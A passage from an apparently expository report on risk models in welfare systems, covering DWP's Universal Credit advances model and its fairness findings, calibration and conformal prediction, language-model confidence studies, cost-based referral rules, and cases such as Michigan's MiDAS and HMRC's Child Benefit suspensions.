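DWP's model for Universal Credit advances comes closer than the Dutch system to using a risk score only to select requests for review, because DWP hides the score from the employee who reviews the request. This avoids the Dutch problem of giving caseworkers a score without explaining it, but it also means the employee cannot tell a claimant why their request was reviewed.

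The department defends the model first by pointing to the volume of advances it pays, which reached 1.4 million in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP used to require every claimant to attend an appointment and prove their circumstances before it paid an advance. Returning to that rule would burden all honest claimants to catch a few dishonest ones, whereas the model briefly delays only the honest requests it flags. Refusing an advance also leaves the underlying Universal Credit claim open.

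The model's direct savings are modest. Peter Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told MPs in a letter headed *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that they came to less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after review. He argued that DWP's controls as a whole had prevented much more. Auditors had estimated fraud in advances at £100 million to £150 million over an 18-month period before 2020, and DWP's estimate for 2024-25 was between zero and £60 million. But Schofield acknowledged that DWP has no programme of random checks to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the model.

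Outsiders also can't work out how many honest people the model flags, because DWP publishes the number of rejections but withholds how widely it uses the model. If 22% of the flags were right, as in the example above, 7,000 rejections would mean that about 24,500 honest requests were held up for review. The real number could be much lower or higher.

Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* estimates that the model profiles around a million people a year. The campaign group accuses DWP of going to court to keep details of its data risks secret. An earlier internal analysis became public only after a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. It found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud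 detection system*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", as quoted in Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. DWP agreed to publish its analysis.

### What the fairness findings show

DWP's resulting assessment, published in July 2025, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flags each group's requests and how often a caseworker then refuses a flagged request, which DWP counts as a correct flag. For each measure, DWP divides a group's rate by that of the largest group and calls the result "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

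| Group | How often the model flags them | How often staff refuse flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 34 | More than those aged 35 to 44 | More |
| Some groups aged 45 and over | More than those aged 35 to 44 | Less |
| Couples | More than single claimants | More |
| People who report an illness | More than others | More |
| Non-UK nationals | More than UK nationals | About the same |

DWP considers a higher flag rate for a group acceptable if the group's refusal rate is also higher, since the model may then be finding real fraud. It adds that fraudsters often lie about their circumstances, so a high rate in a group does not mean its real members are more dishonest.

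The results for older claimants fail DWP's own test. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 claimants in the earlier example are older, and 2% of claims in each age group contain an error. The model still catches 70% of errors in both groups, but it wrongly flags 10% of correct claims from older people and 3.75% of those from younger people. It would still flag 6,300 claims in total. But only 12.5% of its flags on older people would be right, compared with 28% for younger people, a difference that a single accuracy figure for the whole model would not show.

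Honest non-UK nationals bear more of the burden of review, even though the model could be called fair in the sense that a flag is about as likely to lead to a refusal for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. If the model flagged 10% of requests from non-UK nationals and 5% of those from UK nationals, and 22% of the flags were right in both groups, 78% of the flagged requests in each group would be honest. Honest requests held up for review would then make up 7.8% of all requests from non-UK nationals and 3.9% of those from UK nationals.

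Both comparisons also assume that caseworkers decided correctly. If they refused doubtful requests from foreigners more readily than those from other applicants, the refusal rates could be equal even though the model's flags on foreigners were less accurate. The Dutch figure of 60 to 70% has the same weakness.

The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined confidential material about the model and was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in it (IMA, 2026). This differs from the Dutch model, but the gap in flag rates shows that other features of a claim can still separate the groups, much as the age of a citizen service number did.

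DWP could not test for bias by race or disability because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. It still found "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running while promising to retrain it. The findings support the retraining more than the reassurance, because age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could measure and the model did badly on it.

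### From new requests to existing claims

DWP is now trying the approach on people who already receive Universal Credit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that DWP has begun a limited live test of a model that picks claims for a Targeted Case Review, with staff making all the decisions. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether a claimant is getting the right amount, and may find that DWP is paying too little as well as too much.

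The base rate is higher for this use than for the hunt for fraudulent advances. DWP overpaid 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025-26, down from a peak of 14.7% in 2021-22, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). This is a share of money rather than claims, but it suggests that errors are common enough for a decent model to be right fairly often. Most of the reviews' value would also come from correcting mistakes, which can be done without accusing anyone. But DWP is counting on the reviews to help it save £14.6 billion by 2030-31 through its work on fraud, error and debt. That target could push staff to look harder for overpayments than for underpayments, as the Dutch tax authority's need to cover its costs did.

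Critics of the test worry about bias, secrecy and stress for claimants. A review can harm claimants however the department selects the claim. *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (Disability News Service, December 2026) reported on a woman whose claim DWP had reviewed repeatedly despite knowing of her history of suicidal thoughts. Any of the thousands of wrong flags in a base-rate table can harm someone in her position.

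MPs have struggled to get the figures they need to judge any of this. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the rates differed between protected groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records DWP's reply that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply gave none of the figures Spencer had asked for, and it is true only if reviewing a suspected fraudulent advance does not count as an investigation.

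## Measuring how sure a model is

To answer Spencer's question about how many referrals proved right, an agency has to compare its model's estimates with the truth about each case. American states can do this more easily than DWP because they must audit a random sample of SNAP households every month. Auditors review the file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances.

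Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, built a risk model from public records of these audits. The model was trained on cases from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, then estimated the chance that each 2024 benefit was wrong by more than $56, that year's tolerance for error. Its inputs were household size, income, deductions, housing costs, the benefit as a share of the maximum, and the time since the household's last approval. It used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the earlier ones' errors.

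Chohlas-Wood used the resulting probabilities only to decide which cases reviewers should open first, and halving all of them would not change that order. The exact values matter when an agency tells a caseworker that a claim has a 30% chance of error, or uses that figure to decide whether a review is worth its cost.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose a model scores 10,000 claims and auditors then check every one. The table compares the model's predictions with the share of claims in which the auditors find an error.

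| Predicted chance of error | Claims | Observed: all claims | Observed: steady pay | Observed: irregular pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 60% | 55% | 80% |

Across all claims, this model is perfectly calibrated because the predicted and observed rates match on every row. But on every row it understates the risk for the 1,400 claims from people with irregular pay, like Rosa in the Connecticut café. It slightly overstates the risk for the other 8,600, and the two errors cancel out.

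The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of claims. Here it is zero overall, about 2.5 percentage points for people with steady pay and about 15 for people with irregular pay. An agency that looked only at the overall figure would review too few irregular earners, and some would keep receiving too little. DWP's results for older claimants suggest the opposite mistake.

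Subgroup figures need plenty of audited cases. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 20 claims in a group a 30% chance of error, the number of errors will be between four and eight only about three-quarters of the time. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by comparing each calibration error with the error that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance in a sample of the same size.

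The audits also have to cover the right claims. Without random checks on advances, DWP cannot tell whether requests with low scores are low-risk. The public SNAP records leave out households that auditors found ineligible, so a model trained on those records can estimate the chance that an eligible household gets the wrong amount, but not the chance that a household should have received nothing.

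Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. In the table, 21% of claims contain an error, so a model that gave every claim a 21% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which claims to review. The Brier score, where lower is better, reveals this weakness. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of an error and y is 1 if the claim had an error and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 30% scores 0.49 if there was an error and 0.09 if there wasn't.

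The model in the table has a Brier score of 0.141, while predicting 21% for every claim scores 0.166. The difference comes entirely from the model's ability to separate risky claims from safe ones, which statisticians call resolution. But the Brier score, like calibration error, is an average over everyone, so agencies need to calculate it separately for groups such as irregular earners.

### Conformal prediction

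Conformal prediction replaces the single probability with a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. For example, a model might estimate whether an award is correct, too high or too low, and the agency might accept lists that leave out the right answer 10% of the time.

1. The agency sets aside 999 audited claims that the model did not learn from.
2. It gives each of these claims a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the model's output fits the truth. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If an award was too high and the model had put the chance of that at 22%, the score is 0.78.
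3. It sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest as the cut-off. (The rank is 90% of 1,000, which counts the new claim along with the old ones.) Suppose the cut-off is 0.85.
4. For a new claim, it works out the score that each possible answer would have if it were true, and lists every answer at or below the cut-off.

For Rosa's award, the model gives 70% to "correct", 22% to "too high" and 8% to "too low". The scores are 0.30, 0.78 and 0.92, so her list is "correct or too high".

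If Rosa's claim comes from the same mix of cases as the other 999, the score of its true answer is equally likely to hold any rank among all 1,000 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the list contains the true answer. This holds for any model, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, but a bad model produces longer lists.

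The 90% is an average over all claims. If 80% of claimants have steady pay and their lists are right 95% of the time, the guarantee would still hold even if the lists for everyone else were right only 70% of the time. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) notes that an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without further assumptions about the data. The agency has no other claims exactly like Rosa's to check against, so in general it could promise her 90% only by listing nearly every answer. If the agency has audited enough claims from irregular earners, it can calculate a separate cut-off that gives them a guarantee as a group.

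The guarantee no longer holds if the rules change. If Connecticut told caseworkers to average twelve weeks of income for every shift worker, many awards that were correct under the old rule would be wrong, and the agency could no longer use the 999 old claims to estimate how often the model errs. It would have to audit claims under the new rule before it could promise 90% again.

### Confidence in a language model's answer

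Language models also often get new rules wrong, and the confidence they report gives little warning of these errors. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10. On the ten problems about a 2018 amendment and related changes, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five, but their average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4. Across the whole test, Meta AI gave 19 wrong answers and rated its confidence in each at nine or above. The prompt told each system to answer as a senior judge, which may have raised the confidence scores.

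Asking a language model for a score is one of three common ways to estimate its confidence. Another is to read the probabilities the model calculates as it writes. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability, so the probability of "yes" can serve as its confidence in that answer. A third is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers tell Rosa's caseworker to use the last 30 days, the confidence in that answer is 80%.

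Stated confidence was unreliable in a recent test on American case law. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) asked models to pick the legal ruling for which a court had cited a case, and in about a third of the questions no option was correct. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna still picked a ruling in 60% of the questions with no correct option, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Its calibration error was 29 percentage points, compared with 7 and 8 for two "decision models", a new kind of system that returns a probability for each option instead of text.

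TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026, and trains it by rewarding probabilities that match outcomes. Sharma and colleagues asked Jev to prioritize customer requests under a written rule, then removed a fact the rule depended on, so that two priority levels fitted equally well. Jev still gave one level a probability of 89%, although it was underconfident on most questions with complete facts. Rewording the rule without changing its meaning changed Jev's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

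Agreement across repeated answers has usually done better than stated confidence when researchers compared them on the same questions. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested all three methods on models from 2024. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement in small open models. The table gives Brier scores, which are comparable only within a row because the questions differ between rows.

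| Test | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, factual questions | 0.279 | 0.523 | 0.187 |
| Nan and colleagues: GPT-4o, factual questions | 0.443 | Not available | 0.118 |
| Ghosh and colleagues: Qwen2.5 models, facts and maths | 0.171 | Not tested | 0.147 |

In the Qwen2.5 test, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement, about 3 percentage points against 7. This was because it stayed close to the overall share of right answers, much like the model that gave every claim 21%. Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, which more than made up for its worse calibration.

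A model's stated confidence may not measure its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence followed a model's readiness to commit to an answer, while calibrated token probabilities followed correctness more closely. In the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, stated confidence was a poor guide even to commitment. The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but they declined to answer 27% of those same questions when a wrong answer lost two points and a right one earned one.

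Agreement among a model's repeated answers doesn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 American appeal cases to several models 20 times each. Claude 3.5's answers varied in only 10.6% of the cases but matched the court's result just 53% of the time. The judges had split on these cases, and the models date from 2024. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, also found consistent errors in newer models' answers to questions about contracts. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on coding tasks. The tenth of answers with the highest stated confidence were right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the tenth with the most agreement.

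Token probabilities are harder to use because most deployed models do not reveal them, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026). They also depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The chance that a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one rose from 57% to 76%. The figure for stated confidence was 70%, so either method could do better, depending on the prompt.

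As with risk models, averages can hide large errors. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, errors that would partly cancel out in a mixed test. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated on English exam questions, but in African languages the calibration error was 56 percentage points for stated confidence and 43 for token probabilities. An agency that tested its policy tool only in English would miss such a gap.

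None of these tests used benefits cases. The closest evidence is from *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). It tested 11 models on questions from the UK government's website, including questions about benefits. The models declined to answer fewer than 2% of the questions, though their accuracy varied widely from question to question. The study did not measure confidence.

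An agency therefore has to run its own test, using policy questions whose answers it knows. The test should include recently changed rules and cases missing a necessary fact, because the models above gave false assurance on those. Choosing the most accurate model is not a substitute for this test. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models, and the most accurate one was not the best calibrated.

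### Equally accurate models that disagree about Rosa

Even perfect calibration doesn't determine which risk score a model should give a particular person. For example, two teams might try to improve on the model in the first table for the 3,000 claims it scored at 30%.

One team adds the claimant's pay pattern to its model. Half of the 600 irregular earners had an error in their claims, so Rosa's score rises to 50%. People with steady pay now score 25%. The other team adds the time since the last approval instead. Of the 3,000 claims, 600 were newly approved, and only 60 of those had errors. Rosa's claim is also new, so this model scores it at 10%. It scores older claims at 35%.

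Both models are calibrated across the 3,000 claims and have a Brier score of exactly 0.20. If the agency reviews every claim above 40%, it will review Rosa's under one team's model but not the other's.

Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured it in models that predict violent reoffending. For 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people, the best model's prediction was contradicted by at least one other model whose accuracy was within one percentage point. The problem can be less severe. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that equally accurate models agreed about prisoners much more often than in the theoretical worst case.

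Some scholars conclude that a person has no single true risk for a model to find. A probability of error describes how often errors occur in some group, and Rosa belongs to many groups, such as irregular earners, new claimants and café workers, each with its own rate. Narrowing the group until it fits Rosa perfectly leaves one claim, which either contains an error or does not. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) made the argument in medicine, where valid methods can give the same patient very different risks. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) examines what could justify consequential decisions if the data do not fix an individual's probability.

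Auditors can test the disagreement by checking claims from people who, like Rosa, have both irregular pay and a new claim. If 28% of those claims contain an error, both models are wrong about this group and the agency can correct them. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) describes a procedure, Reconcile, that uses such disagreements to improve models until they rarely differ by much. This requires enough audited cases in each disputed group, so it can narrow the range for Rosa but can't test a group that contains only her.

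*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem", because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. A benefits agency's choice of groups is a policy decision, and the agency should publish it along with the calibration figures for each group.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the equally good models. Rosa would then score 10% and avoid a review. That helps her if her award is correct or too high, but if it is too low, she loses a chance for someone to notice.

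### Why one percentage is not enough

Suppose a tool combines the doubts about facts, rule and prediction in Rosa's case into one figure. It could multiply a 90% chance that the payslips are complete, an 85% chance that 30 days is the right period and a 92% chance that nothing else is wrong to get about 70%. Many other combinations give the same result, so nobody can tell from the figure which doubt matters most. The 85% also treats one period as correct, although the rule leaves that choice to judgment. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, a legal expert compared contradictory answers from the models and found no unsound reasoning. The models had weighed the same arguments differently.

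Experiments suggest that software can at least partly separate these doubts. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into tax cases, such as a couple who filed both jointly and separately. When asked for the tax due, the four most accurate models still gave the original answer 63 to 76% of the time. When asked only to check the facts, the same models detected 75 to 83% of the contradictions.

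Nan and colleagues had a second model read ten answers to a question and judge whether the uncertainty came from an unclear question, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the question greatly reduced disagreement among the answers when the second model had labelled the question unclear, but had little effect when it had found missing knowledge.

Pointing to a specific problem could also save reviewers' time. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, reviewing SNAP cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags for particular discrepancies. That result assumes the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and 80% of its flags would be right. Nobody has yet shown this accuracy with real case files. The AI also could not flag a job that the claimant never mentioned.

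A separated statement for Rosa's caseworker might look like this:

| Source of doubt | What the statement says | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The payslip for the $180 week is missing. A new-hire match lists a second employer, which may be the café's parent company. | A payroll record from the café |
| Rule | The last 30 days give $1,397.50 a month and the last twelve weeks give $1,161. Policy allows a longer period if the last 30 days are not typical. | The caseworker's choice, with a written reason |
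| Prediction | Auditors found errors in 30% of claims with this score, and in 50% of those from people with irregular pay. The audits predate any rule change. | More audits by the agency |

Caseworkers would still have to read and use it properly, but Rosa would have specific points to contest.

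## Deciding which cases go to a person

A caseworker will read that statement only if the agency refers Rosa's claim to a person, and no agency can refer every claim. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development considered having staff process every annual review of certain benefits but dropped the idea because it could not employ enough people, according to its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*. An agency therefore has to decide which claims to refer and what happens to the payment while a claim waits.

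### Weighing a review against a mistake

Let p be the probability that a claimant is ineligible. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $2,000, including the harm to the household, a wrongful payment costs $400 and a review costs $60. If reviewers are always right, the expected cost of each option is:

- 400p for paying automatically
- 2,000(1 − p) for refusing automatically
- 60 for a review

Automatic payment is cheapest when 400p is less than 60, which means p is below 0.15. Automatic refusal is cheapest only when 2,000(1 − p) is less than 60, which means p is above 0.97. In between, a person should review the claim.

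Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they pay 20% of the ineligible claimants they see and refuse 5% of the eligible ones. A review then costs 60 + 400 × 0.2p + 2,000 × 0.05(1 − p), or 160 − 20p.

| Chance of ineligibility | Pay automatically | Refuse automatically | Review, no mistakes | Review, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | $1,900 | $60 | $159 |
| 30% | $120 | $1,400 | $60 | $154 |
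| 60% | $240 | $800 | $60 | $148 |
| 98% | $392 | $40 | $60 | $140 |

Automatic payment now has the lowest expected loss when a claimant's chance of being ineligible is up to about 38%, so the agency should automatically pay a claimant with a 30% chance. If reviewers wrongly refused 10% of eligible claimants instead of 5%, that threshold would rise to 50%.

The $60 also leaves out what claimants lose while they wait. If the agency withholds payment during the review and this costs each eligible claimant $100, the limit for automatic payment rises from 0.15 to 0.32, even if reviewers make no mistakes.

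All these limits depend on the prices, which are value judgments. An agency that priced a wrongful refusal at $400, the same as a wrongful payment, would start refusing automatically at 0.85. An agency that cared only about SNAP's payment error rate would price a wrongful refusal at $0, which would make refusing everyone its cheapest policy.

Some people object to putting any price on a wrongful refusal. If 100 claimants each have a 98% chance of being ineligible, reviewing them all costs $6,000, while refusing them all wrongs about two eligible people, at a cost of $4,000. Under the rule, all 100 would be refused, but the eligible claimants have a legal right to the benefit regardless of what a review costs.

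A defender of the rule can reply that every agency with a limited budget accepts some wrong decisions, and that stating the prices at least lets the public debate them. This is a good reply when the choice is between paying and reviewing, since paying someone too readily does not violate their rights, but it is much weaker for automatic refusal. An agency can address the objection at little expense by requiring a person to make every refusal and using costs for the remaining choices. With the prices above and accurate reviewers, this changes the outcome only for claims above 0.97 and adds at most $60 to the cost of each.

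### Four ways to choose

Confidence thresholds apply the cost rule directly. The agency pays claims below one probability and refers the rest, and it can move the threshold as its staffing changes. But the rule works only if the probabilities are right for the people concerned. In the earlier calibration example, claims from irregular earners with a predicted 10% chance of error had errors 19% of the time. An eligibility model with a similar gap would place these claims below the 15% limit when they belong above it. A threshold is also hard to challenge. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that a person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 cannot verify it or test alternatives.

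A model can also learn when to defer to a reviewer. Developers train it on past cases with both the reviewer's decision and the right answer, so that it learns where reviewers do well. Suppose two claims each have a 40% chance of being ineligible, so a simple threshold would treat them alike. Paying either automatically has an expected cost of $160. The first claim involves a possible second employer, and in such cases reviewers miss 5% of ineligible claimants and wrongly refuse 1% of eligible ones. The expected cost of review, including these errors, is $80, so the agency should send the claim to a reviewer. The second involves a self-employed person's accounts, where reviewers miss 30% and wrongly refuse 15%. Review then has an expected cost of $288, so the agency should pay the claim automatically.

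This is the most efficient design in theory, but it needs many cases in which someone established the correct outcome independently of the reviewer. It also goes out of date when the staff change. And if reviewers have been harsh on one group, a model trained to copy their decisions will treat those harsh decisions as correct.

Fixed triggers are easier to explain. The agency refers any claim with missing evidence, conflicting records, a vulnerable claimant or a large sum at stake to a person, whatever the model predicts. Rosa's claim would go to a person because her payslip is missing, even if her risk score were 1%. If the agency didn't refer her claim, she could show that it had broken its own rule.

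Triggers can send a small team more claims than it can review, though. If four triggers each apply to 10% of claims and are independent of each other, about 34% of claims go to a person. A vulnerability trigger also works only if the agency knows about the vulnerability. For example, MSD proposed excusing people from reviews if they had been in hospital for more than 13 weeks, but someone has to tell MSD about the stay.

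The last design lets a machine grant a benefit but never refuse one. New Zealand already automatically grants its Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills. MSD estimated that granting it by hand to more than 900,000 people would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks.

One objection to this design is that claimants often have to repay money they received by mistake, since SNAP agencies reclaim even the overpayments they caused themselves. Reviewers who see only suspicious claims may also come to expect guilt, which is one reason to mix in ordinary claims, as DWP does with advances. An agency could also get around the design by suspending a payment instead of "refusing" it, or by treating an unanswered letter as the claimant's own choice. "Refuse" therefore has to include stopping, suspending and reclaiming a payment.

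### MiDAS: from a mismatch to a finding of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency had no such rule when it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records and opened a fraud case when they disagreed.

Many of the disagreements came from averaging, as in Robodebt. MiDAS spread an employer's quarterly wage total evenly over 13 weeks, so a worker who lost a job partway through the quarter seemed to be hiding income in the later weeks.

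MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and allowed ten days for a reply. The questionnaire included a question about whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. If the claimant did not reply, the system issued a finding of fraud without human review. Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch nor an unopened message is evidence of intent.

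The penalty could reach four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest, so someone wrongly accused of owing $1,000 could be billed more than $5,000. The state collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds.

The automatic findings continued until August 2015. When the agency reviewed 22,427 of them, it found no fraud in about 93%, the error rate that Ho and colleagues give. A flag that is right 7% of the time would not justify even a review at the prices above. A fuller review found an error rate of 85% in roughly 40,000 findings the system made alone, and 44% in about 22,600 where staff played some part. Human involvement seems to have helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and the findings they worked on were still wrong almost half the time.

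In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants who had sued the agency could seek damages for a violation of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes someone's property. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, seven years after the automatic findings stopped.

### Child Benefit: people made the decisions

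In 2025, the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), harmed eligible families even though it had not automated the decision about their Child Benefit. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, who normally have to live in the UK to receive it. To find families who had moved abroad, it asked the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to match its records against airline data.

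The data showed who had planned to fly and could include people who then cancelled. HMRC knew the data could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records first and removed anyone who still seemed to have a UK job, about 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and eventually found 61% of them ineligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC took this high rate as support for suspending payments immediately. But the other 39% were mostly eligible families who lost these payments while they proved their eligibility. Under the cost rule, a 61% chance of ineligibility is a reason to review a claim while paying it.

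The full exercise began in August 2025. The experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary workers. It decided that the payroll check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the Irish land border looked as if they had never returned. Anyone linked to travel in most of Europe received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

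HMRC suspended 23,794 claims. After problems emerged in October, it restored a simpler payroll check, which led it to reinstate 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. HMRC could have spared those families, more than a fifth of the total, by making that check first. Its chief executive, Marks (2026), told MPs that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 claimants were eligible and 9,300, or 39%, were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants were eligible.

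The true share of ineligible claimants is uncertain. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had left the country. But it also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff made every decision to suspend a payment. Requiring a person to make every refusal would have changed nothing, because the staff were following a process that suspended everyone first. When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it moved the payroll check back to the start and gave claimants a month to respond before any suspension. The checks were still useful even though payments continued during the inquiry, as the claimant was ineligible in almost half of the first 650 or so cases HMRC closed.

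### New Zealand: an automatic stop and a human backlog

In March 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development began annual checks on about 330,000 people. The system automatically processes online forms that report no change, while staff handle paper forms and reported changes. Payments stop automatically if the person has not responded by the due date, according to Work and Income's *Confirming your circumstances*.

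Because of a mistake in the law, 16,270 pensioners lost money when their Winter Energy Payments were suspended over late forms. MSD had never intended this, but it had left the necessary clause out of the legislation, so hiring more staff would not have helped the pensioners.

Staff shortages caused the other suspensions. MSD had expected a third of the people who responded to report a change, but about 80% did, and staff had to handle every online reply that reported one. Fewer people also used the online form than MSD had predicted. The backlog led to suspensions for 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 receiving supplementary help, such as housing support. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) acknowledges that some of them "did all the right things". Staff had to go through 51,000 files to find out how many people the backlog had affected.

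The backlog was a human problem, but it cost people money because the process stopped payments before staff had dealt with their forms. If MSD had kept paying anyone who returned a form, the same backlog would mainly have delayed corrections.

It is harder to say what an agency should do when a claimant doesn't reply. Some people don't reply because they know they no longer qualify. Others have moved, are ill or cannot understand the letter. DWP also suspends some benefits during fraud checks. *Risky business*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), reports that DWP acknowledges poor English can delay a claimant's reinstatement.

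If a parent does not say whether a child who is turning 18 is still in education, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development has kept the child on the parent's benefit until the end of that year. To reduce overpayments, it proposed removing the child automatically instead. Before making such a change, an agency could phone a random sample of the parents who did not reply to find out how many were still entitled.

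Automation can also remove a human step that the law requires. Australia changed its law in 2022 to give staff more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reported that nobody updated the mostly automated system, which kept stopping payments incorrectly for more than two years.

### Fitting referrals to the staff available

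A referral rule has to take into account how many claims reviewers can handle. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a week. Its model gives 6,000 of them a 10% chance of being ineligible, 3,000 a 30% chance and 1,000 a 60% chance. With perfect reviewers, the cost rule refers the 4,000 riskier claims. But the agency has 20 reviewers who can each handle 30 claims a week, or 600 in total. The backlog grows by 3,400 claims a week, and after ten weeks it would take more than a year to clear, even with no new referrals.

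The agency could instead review 600 of the riskiest claims and pay the other 3,400. About 1,140 of those payments would be wrong, costing $456,000 a week at the prices above. If the agency held those 3,400 claims for review, about 2,260 eligible people would join the queue every week. Hiring more reviewers would be a better response to the wrong payments than making eligible people wait.

HMRC increased the number of inquiries too quickly to learn from the early cases. It opened 268 in the week of 8 September 2025 and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. In 2026 it started with 50 a week and planned to increase the number only as results came in. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 inquiries and closed about 650, so it could still build a backlog.

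Agencies can also get more out of each hour of review. Chohlas-Wood's simulation, published in November 2026, tested this for SNAP cases that experienced staff recheck before the benefit goes out. It used audited households from fiscal year 2024 in 48 states and the District of Columbia, and compared three ways of directing the reviewers:

- Risk scores alone: reviewers open the riskiest cases and check chosen parts of the file, such as earnings. Each part takes ten minutes, and they have a 50% chance of correcting any errors in it.
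- AI flags alone: a language model compares the documents, the caseworker's entries and the state's policy, then points to specific discrepancies. Checking a flag takes five minutes, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors.
- Both together: reviewers check the flags in the riskiest cases first, then search the files without flags.

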